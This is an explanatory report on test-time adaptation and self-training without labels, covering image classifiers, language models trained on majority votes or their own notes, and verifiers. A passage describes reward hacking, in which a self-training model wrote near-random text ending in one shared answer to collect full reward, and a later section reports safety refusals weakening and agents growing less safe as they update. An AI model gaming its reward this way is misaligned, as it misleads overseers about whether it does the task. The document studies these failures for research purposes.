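An audit removes it by labelling a sample of recent cases from each class. The lowest threshold that would cover 90% of a class is unknown, so the audit uses one of the scores in the sample as an estimate. The safest finite choice is the highest score. It is too low only if every score in the sample falls below the true threshold, and with m labelled cases the probability of that is at most about 0.9ᵐ. For K classes and an overall failure probability of δ, Han and colleagues allow each class a probability of δ/(2K) of a threshold that is too low, and keep the other half of δ for thresholds that are too high. If 1 − α is the required coverage, a finite threshold is possible only when

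m ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α)

With 10 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this is log(0.0025)/log(0.9) = 56.9, so the audit needs 57 labels per class, or 570 altogether. With 60 classes, it needs 74 per class.

With 57 labels the threshold is finite but still inaccurate, because the audit has to use the highest score in the sample, which on average covers about 98% of the class instead of 90%. The classifier then includes that class in many sets where it doesn't belong. With more labels, the audit can use a lower-ranked score that is still very likely to be high enough. But halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels. A simple formula in the paper shows that roughly 4,800 labels per class are enough to keep coverage between 90% and 95% in the 10-class example. A more exact calculation would give a lower number, but Han and colleagues prove that no method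 can avoid this fourfold growth in the worst case.

They compared the size of the audit's sets with those from ordinary thresholds based on target labels, which carry no such joint guarantee. The test used recordings of 60 kinds of action, performed by people who did not appear in the training data. The audit's sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, just above the minimum of 74, and 2.25 times as large with 149.

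An audit requires more labels when some classes are rare, because nobody knows which cases belong to those classes before labelling them. If a class makes up 1% of cases, auditors must label about 5,700 random cases to expect 57 examples of it. In a simulation with 345 classes, the audit needed 91 labels per class. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random cases still left 59% of the classes without a finite threshold.

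### Where methods without labels can succeed

The theory shows that no guarantee can hold under every possible shift without target labels, but a method may still succeed in a particular setting. Han and colleagues note that their own result does not apply if developers have good reason to assume covariate shift, label shift or some other known link between the old data and the new.

Garg and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy, Average Thresholded Confidence, often works well despite their impossibility result. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. If the classifier was wrong on 10% of them, the least confident 10% fall below the threshold. If 25% of new cases later fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled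 photographs, the estimates were wrong by less than one percentage point on average. They were worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar subgroups. On one such benchmark, the average error was 4.2 points with known subgroups and 11.4 with new ones. The method would give the same estimate in both worlds of the flagged machines example.

Thresholds based only on old labels had similarly mixed results in Han and colleagues' tests. When a classifier moved from clip art to photographs, setting a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. But for action recordings from a different dataset and sensor, coverage of the worst class stayed near zero with or without separate thresholds.

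*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses simple examples to illustrate why settings differ in the data they require. Points on a plane belong to different classes, and the learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical position is enough to classify both old and new points, but not which. In the first example, the horizontal position classifies the old points badly, so the old data alone show that the vertical position is the right one. In the second, both positions classify the old points well, but the new points are far from the old ones horizontally and close to them vertically, so unlabelled new points are enough to decide. In the last, both positions fit all the available data equally well but give different answers for the new points, so the learner needs labels to decide, though only a few.

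## Experiments with image classifiers that adapt without labels

Researchers have studied updates without labels most thoroughly in image classifiers, because a photograph can be altered without changing its correct label. They take labelled pictures, add artificial fog, blur or noise, and let a classifier adapt to them without seeing the labels. They then use the labels to count its mistakes. Updating a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive is called test-time adaptation.

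### Three ways to adapt

Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a standard range. For each feature x that the network has computed from a picture, such a layer calculates

x′ = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. Fog changes the mean and the spread, so the later layers receive numbers unlike those they were trained on. The simplest remedy is to recompute μ and σ from the current batch of pictures. This involves no learning, and nothing carries over to the next batch.

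*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. After classifying a batch, Tent calculates the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities of all the classes. Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives all classes the same probability. Tent then changes γ and β slightly to lower the batch's entropy, and the change takes effect from the next batch. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often right and corruption makes a model less confident, so restoring confidence may also correct some of the errors that corruption causes.

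Pseudo-labelling, the third approach, trains the model on its own more confident predictions, as in gradual self-training.

All three approaches worked well at first. One test used small pictures in ten classes, with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The frozen model misclassified 40.8% of the pictures. Recomputing μ and σ cut the error rate to 17.3%, pseudo-labelling to 15.7% and Tent to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from recomputing μ and σ, which involves no learning. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the statistics alone.

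### How predictions collapse

Suppose a classifier examines an image of tissue and gives a probability of 0.6 to "normal" and 0.4 to "tumour". With natural logarithms, the entropy of this prediction is 0.67. At 0.9 against 0.1 it would be 0.33, so minimising entropy pushes the prediction towards "normal". If p is the probability of "normal" and d = log(p/(1 − p)) measures its lead over "tumour", the slope of the entropy is

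dH/dd = −d × p(1 − p)

The slope is negative whenever "normal" is ahead, so increasing the lead always lowers the entropy. If each update increases d by the size of the slope, p rises from 0.60 to 0.62 after one update and to 0.90 after ten. The formula does not include the true answer, so p rises whether or not the model is right. If the tissue is normal, the model is still right and has become more confident. If it is a tumour, the probability of the right answer has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, whereas training on the correct label would have raised it.

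Entropy can fall without any change in the model's answers. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes a shortcut in which the network inflates the raw scores it converts into probabilities. With two classes, doubling both scores would raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.69.

The greater danger is that one update changes settings shared by all images. Suppose a model classifies ten images, five of normal tissue and five of tumours. It gives "normal" a probability of 0.6 for seven of them, including two tumours, and 0.4 for the other three, so eight of its ten answers are right. Each update can change only one number, which the model adds to d for every image. The seven images move this number towards "normal" and the other three move it the other way, so the overall change is towards "normal". After seven updates on the same images, with the step size used above, the model classifies all ten as normal. Its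 average entropy has fallen, but its accuracy has dropped from 80% to 50%.

This failure is prediction collapse, in which an adapting model comes to give one or a few answers to every input. Real networks have thousands of scales and shifts and can move different groups of images in different directions, which is why adaptation often helps. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, investigated when it fails, using tissue images from hospitals with different scanners and staining procedures. They started with a model trained at one hospital and applied entropy minimisation at two others, where about half of the images showed tumours:

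| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At Hospital 4, adaptation brought the share of "normal" predictions close to the true figure, although this does not establish that individual predictions improved. At Hospital 5, the adapted model no longer found any tumours. Nielen and colleagues explain that a severe shift moves many images to the wrong side of the boundary between classes before adaptation starts. Entropy minimisation then draws neighbouring images closer together, including those already on the wrong side.

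Their remedy gives each predicted class the same total influence on the update, so each instance of a very common prediction counts for less. They report that this prevented collapse and matched or outperformed earlier methods. But it starts by assuming that the classes are balanced, as they nearly were at these hospitals. At a screening clinic where 85% of samples really were normal, a model could be right to predict "normal" as often as it did at Hospital 5.

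Another common remedy is to ignore uncertain predictions. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) links collapse to the large, erratic updates that these predictions can cause, and filters the predictions out. Confident mistakes still pass the filter, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that entropy minimisation can accumulate errors.

### Slow changes over millions of pictures

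Early experiments usually restored the original model before each new corruption, so errors had little time to build up. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test called Continually Changing Corruptions. Each picture carries two corruptions, one of which fades while the other grows, as fog might turn to rain. A single run contains 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as the previous standard test, but a camera taking 30 pictures a second would produce that many in about three days.

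The test has three levels of difficulty, with nine runs at each. Press and colleagues set the levels so that a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, would be right about 34%, 17% and 2% of the time. They count a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below the frozen model's.

All seven of the existing methods that carried learning from one batch to the next collapsed in at least one setting. Tent scored 3.9% on the easy level, where the frozen model scored 34.1%. ETA is a variant of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble its average earlier output. It seemed stable on the shorter test, scoring 43.8%, but scored 1.1% on the medium level of the new one. EATA, a version of ETA that also penalises large departures from the original weights, did not collapse with ResNet-50 but did with a vision transformer, a different type of network. There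 it scored 38.5% on the medium level, compared with 42.0% for the frozen transformer.

A model that only recomputed μ and σ for each batch, without any learning, did not collapse. It scored 42.6%, 27.9% and 6.8% on the three levels, well above the frozen model. Errors could not accumulate because it calculated μ and σ afresh for every batch.

Press and colleagues then tried a simple baseline, RDumb, which runs ETA and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. It beat every other method in the main comparison, scoring 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6%. Frequent resets lose little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. In their tests, it reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had risen. But even with resets, adapting can be worse than leaving the model alone. With one type of transformer on the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0% and the frozen model 9.3%.

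### Resetting when predictions narrow

A reset on a fixed schedule may come too late, or may discard useful learning. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 percentage points on average. They replaced the schedule with a rule that responds to the model's own predictions:

1. For each batch, average the model's raw scores for every class and convert the averages into probabilities.
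2. Calculate the concentration of these probabilities, C = Σ p log p, which is the negative of their entropy. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if all are equally likely, −2.3 if the probability is spread evenly over ten classes, and 0 if one class has all of it.
3. Compare C with a running average of its earlier values, and reset part of the model if C is higher.
4. Restore the layers nearest the output, which are usually the first that wrong pseudo-labels damage. For ResNet-50, the share of layers restored is 0.5 + 20 × the excess of C over its average, up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets them all.

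After a reset, the running average returns to a high starting value so that the rule doesn't trigger again immediately. The method also pulls the most important parameters back towards values learned before the reset, so that the model keeps more of its earlier adaptation.

Lim and colleagues tested the rule on the benchmark from *RDumb*, mainly in combination with ROID, a method that blends some of the original weights back into the model as it adapts. The percentages of correct answers with ResNet-50 were:

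| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with scheduled full resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

These gains are large, and they lasted through runs of millions of pictures. On the medium level, the best method classified 43% of pictures correctly, compared with 17% for the frozen model. On the two easier levels, most of the improvement came from ROID itself, and adaptive resets added only 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points. On the hard level, adaptive resets added 9.7 points, but the much-improved classifier still got more than three quarters of the pictures wrong, which is too many for most uses.

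Another test cycled through the same four corruptions 20 times. ROID with adaptive resets improved from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last, while ROID with scheduled full resets went from 35.6% to 35.8%. The frozen model scored 3.1%. When old conditions return, a model can therefore benefit from keeping some of what it has learned.

The rule has the same limitation as the reweighting method for tissue images. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, nobody can tell whether predictions have narrowed because the model is collapsing or because the pictures now come from fewer classes. They argue that nobody needs to know, because a reset triggered by a false alarm still interrupts a lopsided update. In one experiment, allowing more false alarms improved accuracy.

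Batch size also matters. On an easy run with only four pictures per batch, ROID with adaptive resets scored 25.6%, while the frozen model scored 33.9%. With one picture at a time, all the continually adapting methods scored close to random guessing. A system that receives pictures one at a time would have to collect several before updating.

The results also depend on implementation details that are hard for outsiders to see. Lim and colleagues reran the earlier methods in a shared code base. EATA scored 0.8% on the hard level, where Press and colleagues had reported 8.7%, and ETA scored 19.0% on the medium level, where they had reported 1.1%. By the definition of collapse in *RDumb*, on these levels EATA collapsed only in the test by Lim and colleagues, and ETA only in the test by Press and colleagues.

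### Where the experiments rely on labels

All of these classifiers first learned their task from labels. Wang and colleagues state that Tent needs a model already trained for the supervised task, because it receives no supervision later. Each reset also restores weights learned from correct answers, and ROID continually mixes such weights in. The experiments therefore show that a model trained on labels can sometimes adjust to new conditions without new labels, but not that it could keep adapting indefinitely without a trusted version to return to.

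Researchers also use labels to choose a method's settings, such as the size of each update or the time between resets. Press and colleagues chose to reset every 1,000 batches by measuring accuracy on four corruptions held out from the main test. Every interval from 500 to 2,000 batches scored between 46.0% and 46.7%, so the exact choice made fairly little difference. But when Lim and colleagues tried fixed intervals in a variant of their method, resetting every 1,000 batches scored 16.0% on the easy level and resetting every 20,000 scored 49.8%.

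Lim and colleagues tuned their settings on 5% of one hard run and then used them everywhere. That run has the same speed and random seed as one of the nine hard runs in their results, so the tuning and test data may overlap. Even if they do, that can't account for the gain, because the average without that run is still 22.1%. One of the other formulas they considered for updating the running average of C scored 51.5% on the easy level, slightly better than the one they chose, but 0.3% on the hard level. They could easily have picked it if they hadn't had labelled pictures from difficult conditions.

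In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for developers to choose settings without labels, using seven adaptation methods and five datasets. One way was to pick the setting with the lowest entropy. On small corrupted pictures in 100 classes, this left Tent with an accuracy of 5.3%, compared with 53.6% for the frozen model and 60.2% for Tent with its best setting. A collapsed model makes confident predictions on every image, so choosing the lowest entropy favoured settings that caused collapse.

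Other criteria for choosing settings without labels worked for some methods and failed for others. One favoured settings under which the model gave similar answers to slightly altered copies of a picture. With this criterion, Tent scored 59.6%, close to its best, but AdaContrast scored 38.0%, compared with 64.4% at its best setting. Cygert and colleagues matched criteria to types of method, which usually gave results within a few points of the best, but this stopped working reliably when they made adaptation harder.

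Choosing settings using labels for just 100 randomly chosen test pictures was much more dependable. On the same dataset, it led to settings within one point of the best for Tent, AdaContrast and three other methods. A sample this small can't rank good settings precisely, because it measures an accuracy of 60% only to within about ten points either way, but it can prevent the worst failures, such as choosing a setting whose accuracy has collapsed to 5%.

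MEMO was the only adapting method that was robust to how its settings were chosen. It scored about 60% on this dataset in every case, but it required a lot of computation. MEMO restores the original model after every picture. Like recomputing μ and σ for each batch, this leaves no lasting change, so it avoids the main risk of a self-updating system.

AdaContrast, MEMO and one other method may have had a further advantage. Cygert and colleagues note that these methods alter images as part of their training, and that some of the alterations resemble the corruptions in the tests.

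### Natural shifts and changed answers

Fog changes a picture of a dog but not its correct label, so these experiments mostly test covariate shift. Most also keep the classes about equally common. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that in practice covariate shift often occurs together with label shift, a change in how common each class is. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that most evaluations cover no more than tens of shifts, while a system in long-term use might encounter hundreds or thousands.

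Results on more natural shifts are mixed. Tent cut the error rate of a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers from 18.2% to 8.2% when it was tested on handwritten digits. When the classifier was trained on handwriting and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Lim and colleagues also tested repeated changes between clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. Average accuracy over 20 rounds was 32.5% for the frozen model, 46.2% for ROID, and 46.5% for ROID with adaptive resets. Adaptation clearly helped here, but the resets added only 0.3 percentage points, after making a large difference under severe corruption.

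Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real use. *MoETTA* (2025) mixes corrupted photographs with sketches, artistic renditions and difficult natural pictures, so that a model can't adapt to one kind at a time. *ADVMEM* (2025) uses sequences that follow the same object through a video, because real cameras rarely produce pictures in random order. Its corruptions are still artificial, however. The tissue images from different hospitals are closer to real use, and Nielen and colleagues argue that techniques tuned on artificial corruptions do not transfer reliably to medicine.

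Even the hospital test does not change what the labels mean, since a tumour is still a tumour under another scanner. Concept drift changes which label is probably correct for the same image. Suppose a model trained before 2020 still gives bacterial pneumonia a probability of 0.9 for a patchy lung opacity that is now more likely to be COVID-19. Entropy minimisation would push that probability towards 1. Resetting the model would restore the old answer, because the model learned it from its original labels.

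## Experiments with language models that train on their own outputs

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes. A large language model can also work through a problem, attempt it again in a different way and write study material for itself, so its developers have more ways to replace missing labels. They have tried three main substitutes:

| Substitute | What the model trains on | Where the information about correctness comes from |
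| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Its own solutions, with a reward for the most common answer | What the model learned in earlier training |
| Self-written notes | Statements it derives from a new text | The text, which developers assume to be true |
| Verifier | Its own solutions, with a reward for passing an automatic check | Rules outside the model, such as a program's tests or the laws of logic |

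Agreement among a model's own outputs adds no new information about the world, so it can only help the model make better use of what it has already learned. Notes on a text and verifiers do add outside information, but the text can be wrong, and a verifier checks only what its rules cover.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earned a reward. In mathematics, developers usually give the reward when the final answer matches the known correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaced the known answer with a vote:

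1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution that ends in this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the updated model takes part in the next vote.

Zuo and colleagues ran this on benchmark questions without using the answers, and then scored the model on the same questions. A deployed system that learns from the questions it receives would be in a similar position. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, had these percentages of correct answers:

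| Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 (problems at five levels of difficulty) | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 |

After training on one benchmark, the model also improved on the others. On MATH-500, training on votes worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers to the same questions. Most of the other models that Zuo and colleagues tried also improved, though a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

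Some of these gains may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which suggests that something other than difficulty held it back. After training, it solved 71.2% and 76.3%, and the average length of its solutions to the easiest problems fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The experiment limited solutions to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have improved partly by learning to finish within that limit and state its answer clearly.

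Developers can also use voting without changing the model, by collecting several answers and returning the most common one. Zuo and colleagues report that single answers from the trained model were more accurate than majority votes from the original. But Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found only limited gains from a very similar method when they compared majority votes from both models. Anyone considering such updates should therefore compare them with majority votes from a frozen model.

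### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers two questions many times. The correct answer to question A is 12, and the model gives it in 60% of attempts. The correct answer to question B is 7, but the model answers 9 in 50% of attempts, 7 in 30% and something else in the remaining 20%. Suppose also that each round of training triples the odds of the most common answer and reduces the others in proportion:

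| | A: share answering 12 (right) | B: share answering 9 (wrong) | B: share answering 7 (right) | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 60% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| After one round | 82% | 75% | 15% | 48% |
| After two rounds | 93% | 90% | 6% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises even though the model now almost never gives the correct answer to question B. Without labels, developers see only that agreement has risen on both questions. Cases like question B are not unusual. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority answer may reflect a systematic bias on complex reasoning tasks.

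Collecting more votes doesn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If ρ is the chance that a single attempt is right and m is the number of attempts (an odd number, to avoid ties), then

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²) if ρ > ½

probability of a wrong majority ≥ 1 − exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²) if ρ < ½

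With 65 attempts, the majority is wrong at most 0.6% of the time if each attempt has a 70% chance of being correct (ρ = 0.7), and at least 99.4% of the time if that chance is 30% (ρ = 0.3). More attempts make the vote more stable, so in the second case they make a wrong majority more likely.

Several methods treat weak majorities with caution. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only if it meets strict criteria, and Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the votes are split. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. But such methods would help little with question B after two rounds, when 90% of the attempts agree on the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside supervision, developers generally cannot identify a confident but wrong majority.

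The model improved a lot on AIME even though the first votes picked the correct answer only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues explain that its wrong answers were scattered. When the vote picked a wrong answer, most of the model's other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward. Counting these zero rewards, 92% of the rewards were correct. But the model solved only about 13% of these problems, so a rule that never gave any reward would have been correct about 87% of the time. And whenever the vote is wrong, all the solutions that do get a reward are wrong.

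Training on wrong majority votes is not always harmful. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on small sets of questions remained stable even when the initial majority answer to every question was wrong, and that it can still improve reasoning. Perhaps it strengthens general habits, such as finishing a solution, that are useful whatever the answer.

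### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on three larger collections of problems and tested it on separate ones. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a model trained on correct answers, and on two of the collections it reached about the same peak. On the third, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

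The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. When every attempt ends in the same answer, each one matches the majority and earns the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. The result resembles prediction collapse in image classifiers. It differs from recursive degradation, in which generative models lose quality and variety by training on earlier models' outputs.

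On the 30 AIME problems, by contrast, training on votes did not cause a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues think the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which it could not earn more reward by changing its answers. This result doesn't show how the method would behave in a system that receives new questions every day, since a steady supply of new questions led to collapse in the larger experiment.

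Rewarding confidence has similar problems. Instead of taking a vote, some methods reward the model for assigning high probability to its own words, much as entropy minimisation does for image classifiers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) points out that averaging confidence over a whole solution can hide an uncertain step, so a wrong solution may score higher than a right one.

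He et al. compared a range of rewards based on agreement or confidence. All of them strengthened the model's existing preferences, and accuracy consistently rose and then fell. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on what the model had learned beforehand, not on the training setup. This is stronger evidence of a general limit than one failed run would be, particularly as some of the researchers had also worked on *TTRL*.

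Developers can delay or avoid collapse in several ways. Shafayat and colleagues took the pseudo-labels from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training more stable and about as effective. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise separates the reward from the model being trained. Another option is to train on easier questions. Keeping only the third of the problems with the strongest majorities delayed reward hacking, and selecting them required no labels. The simplest remedy is to stop training in time, but that requires knowing when accuracy has peaked. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model without labels, but they used labels for 1% of the large collection, or about 174 problems, to find the peak and decide which version to keep.

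Encouraging variety can keep a model from collapsing onto a single answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) model a single question with n possible answers. One part of the training rewards agreement, and another, of strength c, pushes all the answers towards equal probability. If c is below 1/n, the model almost always converges on the answer that was most common at the start. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer equally often. Between these limits, which are 0.1 and 0.28 for ten answers, the outcome depends on the starting point. These results do not depend on which answer is correct, and Hwang and Hwang prove that this kind of variety cannot correct a wrong majority.

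A bonus for rare answers can keep the right answer from disappearing from a model's outputs. In Hwang and Hwang's experiment on MATH-500, the bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct but lowered the accuracy of single attempts. It is therefore most useful when something other than a vote can pick out the correct attempt.

### Models that write their own training notes

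A model can learn missing knowledge from a new document. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe *SEAL*, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the model turns each document into its own training material, called a self-edit. In one test, the model read a short passage, listed several of its implications, and trained on both the passage and the list. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it.

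An outer loop taught the model to write more useful notes. For each of 50 passages in a round, the model wrote five self-edits, and the experimenters trained a separate copy on each. They tested every copy on questions with known answers and rewarded the self-edit whose copy improved most. After two rounds, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
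| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

When the model trained on one passage at a time, it gained 14.3 percentage points. Notes written before the outer loop produced 7.0 of these points and required no labels, only a reliable passage. The outer loop added the other 7.3 points, using known answers to the test questions. When the model trained on 200 passages together, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. *SEAL* is therefore evidence that a model can learn from material it writes itself, though *SEAL* used labels to train the model to write that material well.

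The other test used visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. For each self-edit, the model chose from a set of tools, such as rotating or flipping the examples and setting the speed of training. Self-edits led to the correct solution in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before the outer loop, but the 40 attempts covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings chosen by people, which succeeded every time. The reward came from correct solutions to a separate set of 11 puzzles.

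People also wrote the template that *SEAL* filled in, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes. That paper has the model write its own templates instead. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write its own test questions, which would remove the need for known answers. But if the model misread a passage, it could write a false note and then a test question with the same mistake in its answer, and the note would earn a reward.

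When the experimenters updated the model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse completely. They had not included any protection against forgetting, such as replaying old material, so the result does not show how much the model could retain with it. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more, so greater size may not solve the problem.

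### Changes in safety behaviour

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can alter this behaviour even when it is unrelated to safety. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave harmful replies to jailbreak prompts, requests written to get around safety training. They tested five small models on three sets of prompts, before and after training each model on the majority vote among its own answers to mathematics problems. The rate of harmful replies changed by no more than six percentage points in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and fell from 35% to 5% in the remaining one.

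Khattar and colleagues then added 50 harmless requests from a collection of ordinary instructions. Training on this mixture increased harmful replies in all three models they tested. They suggest that the reward strengthened the models' general tendency to do what users ask. This fits an earlier study they cite, in which Qi and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made them more harmful. Refusals therefore also weaken in training that doesn't use votes, and correct labels for harmless tasks don't prevent this.

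The vote may have contributed. It compared the last token of each reply, which makes sense if that token is the answer to a mathematics problem. But two good replies to an ordinary request can end in different words, and a bad one can end in the most common last word. The mixed training also ran for 350 steps and the mathematics training for 250, so the harmless requests were not the only difference.

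Training on one narrow behaviour can also change others. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research on emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a specific kind of bad behaviour began to misbehave in unrelated situations. They also describe a harmless case, in which rewarding a "nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. People chose the training data in both cases, so neither shows how often a self-updating system would change in this way. But both are reasons to test behaviour that an update was not meant to affect.

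Such changes do not require new weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions and improve from experience. Some behaved less safely after accumulating memories, and some introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused software tools. The problems also affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

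### Changing weights or storing text

Text that a chatbot stores as memory is easier to inspect than changed weights. An engineer can read a note that says a customer prefers short answers, but cannot find that preference among millions of altered numbers. Developers have to test the model to find out what a weight update changed, and they may not think to test the behaviour that changed. For example, when small models adapt repeatedly to a user's data, their scores on the new tasks can look fine while their general behaviour deteriorates.

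Even someone who can read every note may be unable to predict what the system will do, because its behaviour depends on which notes it retrieves and how it combines them. A set of individually harmless notes might lead to a harmful action. This is one possible interpretation of the memory problems Shao and colleagues found.

Stored text is also easier to remove than a weight update. An engineer can delete one false note and leave the rest, provided the system has not already copied the error into other notes. Developers can reverse a weight update if they keep the old weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique, makes this simpler by adding a small set of new weights to a frozen model, so removing them restores the original. After 100 updates to the same weights, however, it is hard to undo only the 40th, because the later updates built on it. Restoring the weights from before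 the 40th update would also discard everything the model has learned since.

Weight updates can sometimes teach a model what text in its prompt cannot. In the *SEAL* puzzle test, the model solved none of the puzzles when it had only the examples in its prompt, while self-edits succeeded 72.5% of the time. This comparison is biased towards weight updates, because the researchers picked puzzles that the model could solve after such updates. For facts, text in the prompt may work better. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could fully understand when they were in its prompt, yet after training on them it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Retrieving the right passage from a store would probably have worked better, though retrieval can fail too.

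Some designs combine the two. Transformer describes Titans, a Google architecture in which a small memory module changes its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen. Developers could reset that module without losing the main model, but they could not read its contents like notes. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. For a system that mainly needs to remember facts about its users, a text store is therefore the safer choice, as long as someone also tests how the growing store affects the system's behaviour.

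### What verifiers can replace

A verifier could have corrected the wrong majority on question B. If the question were to solve 3x + 4 = 25, a program could put each proposed answer into the equation. Since 9 gives 31 and 7 gives 25, the program would reward 7 even though only 30% of the attempts chose it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly checks solutions with an external tool, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining a larger share of the votes in each round.

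Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. One research team tested a training method based on this difference, and the model kept improving without the collapse they had seen with rewards for agreement and confidence. They describe the evidence as preliminary, but it suggests that the source of the reward matters more than whether a person labeled each question.

Verifiers differ in how much human work they save. Many experiments with "verifiable rewards" compare the model's answer with a stored correct one, so they still need a label for every question. A set of program tests can check any number of attempts at a task, but someone has to write tests that cover what the program should do. A proof checker needs only a precise statement of the theorem, not a reference proof, but if someone writes the statement incorrectly, it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Shafayat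 and colleagues note that relying on verifiers designed by people brings back some of the work that developers hoped to avoid.

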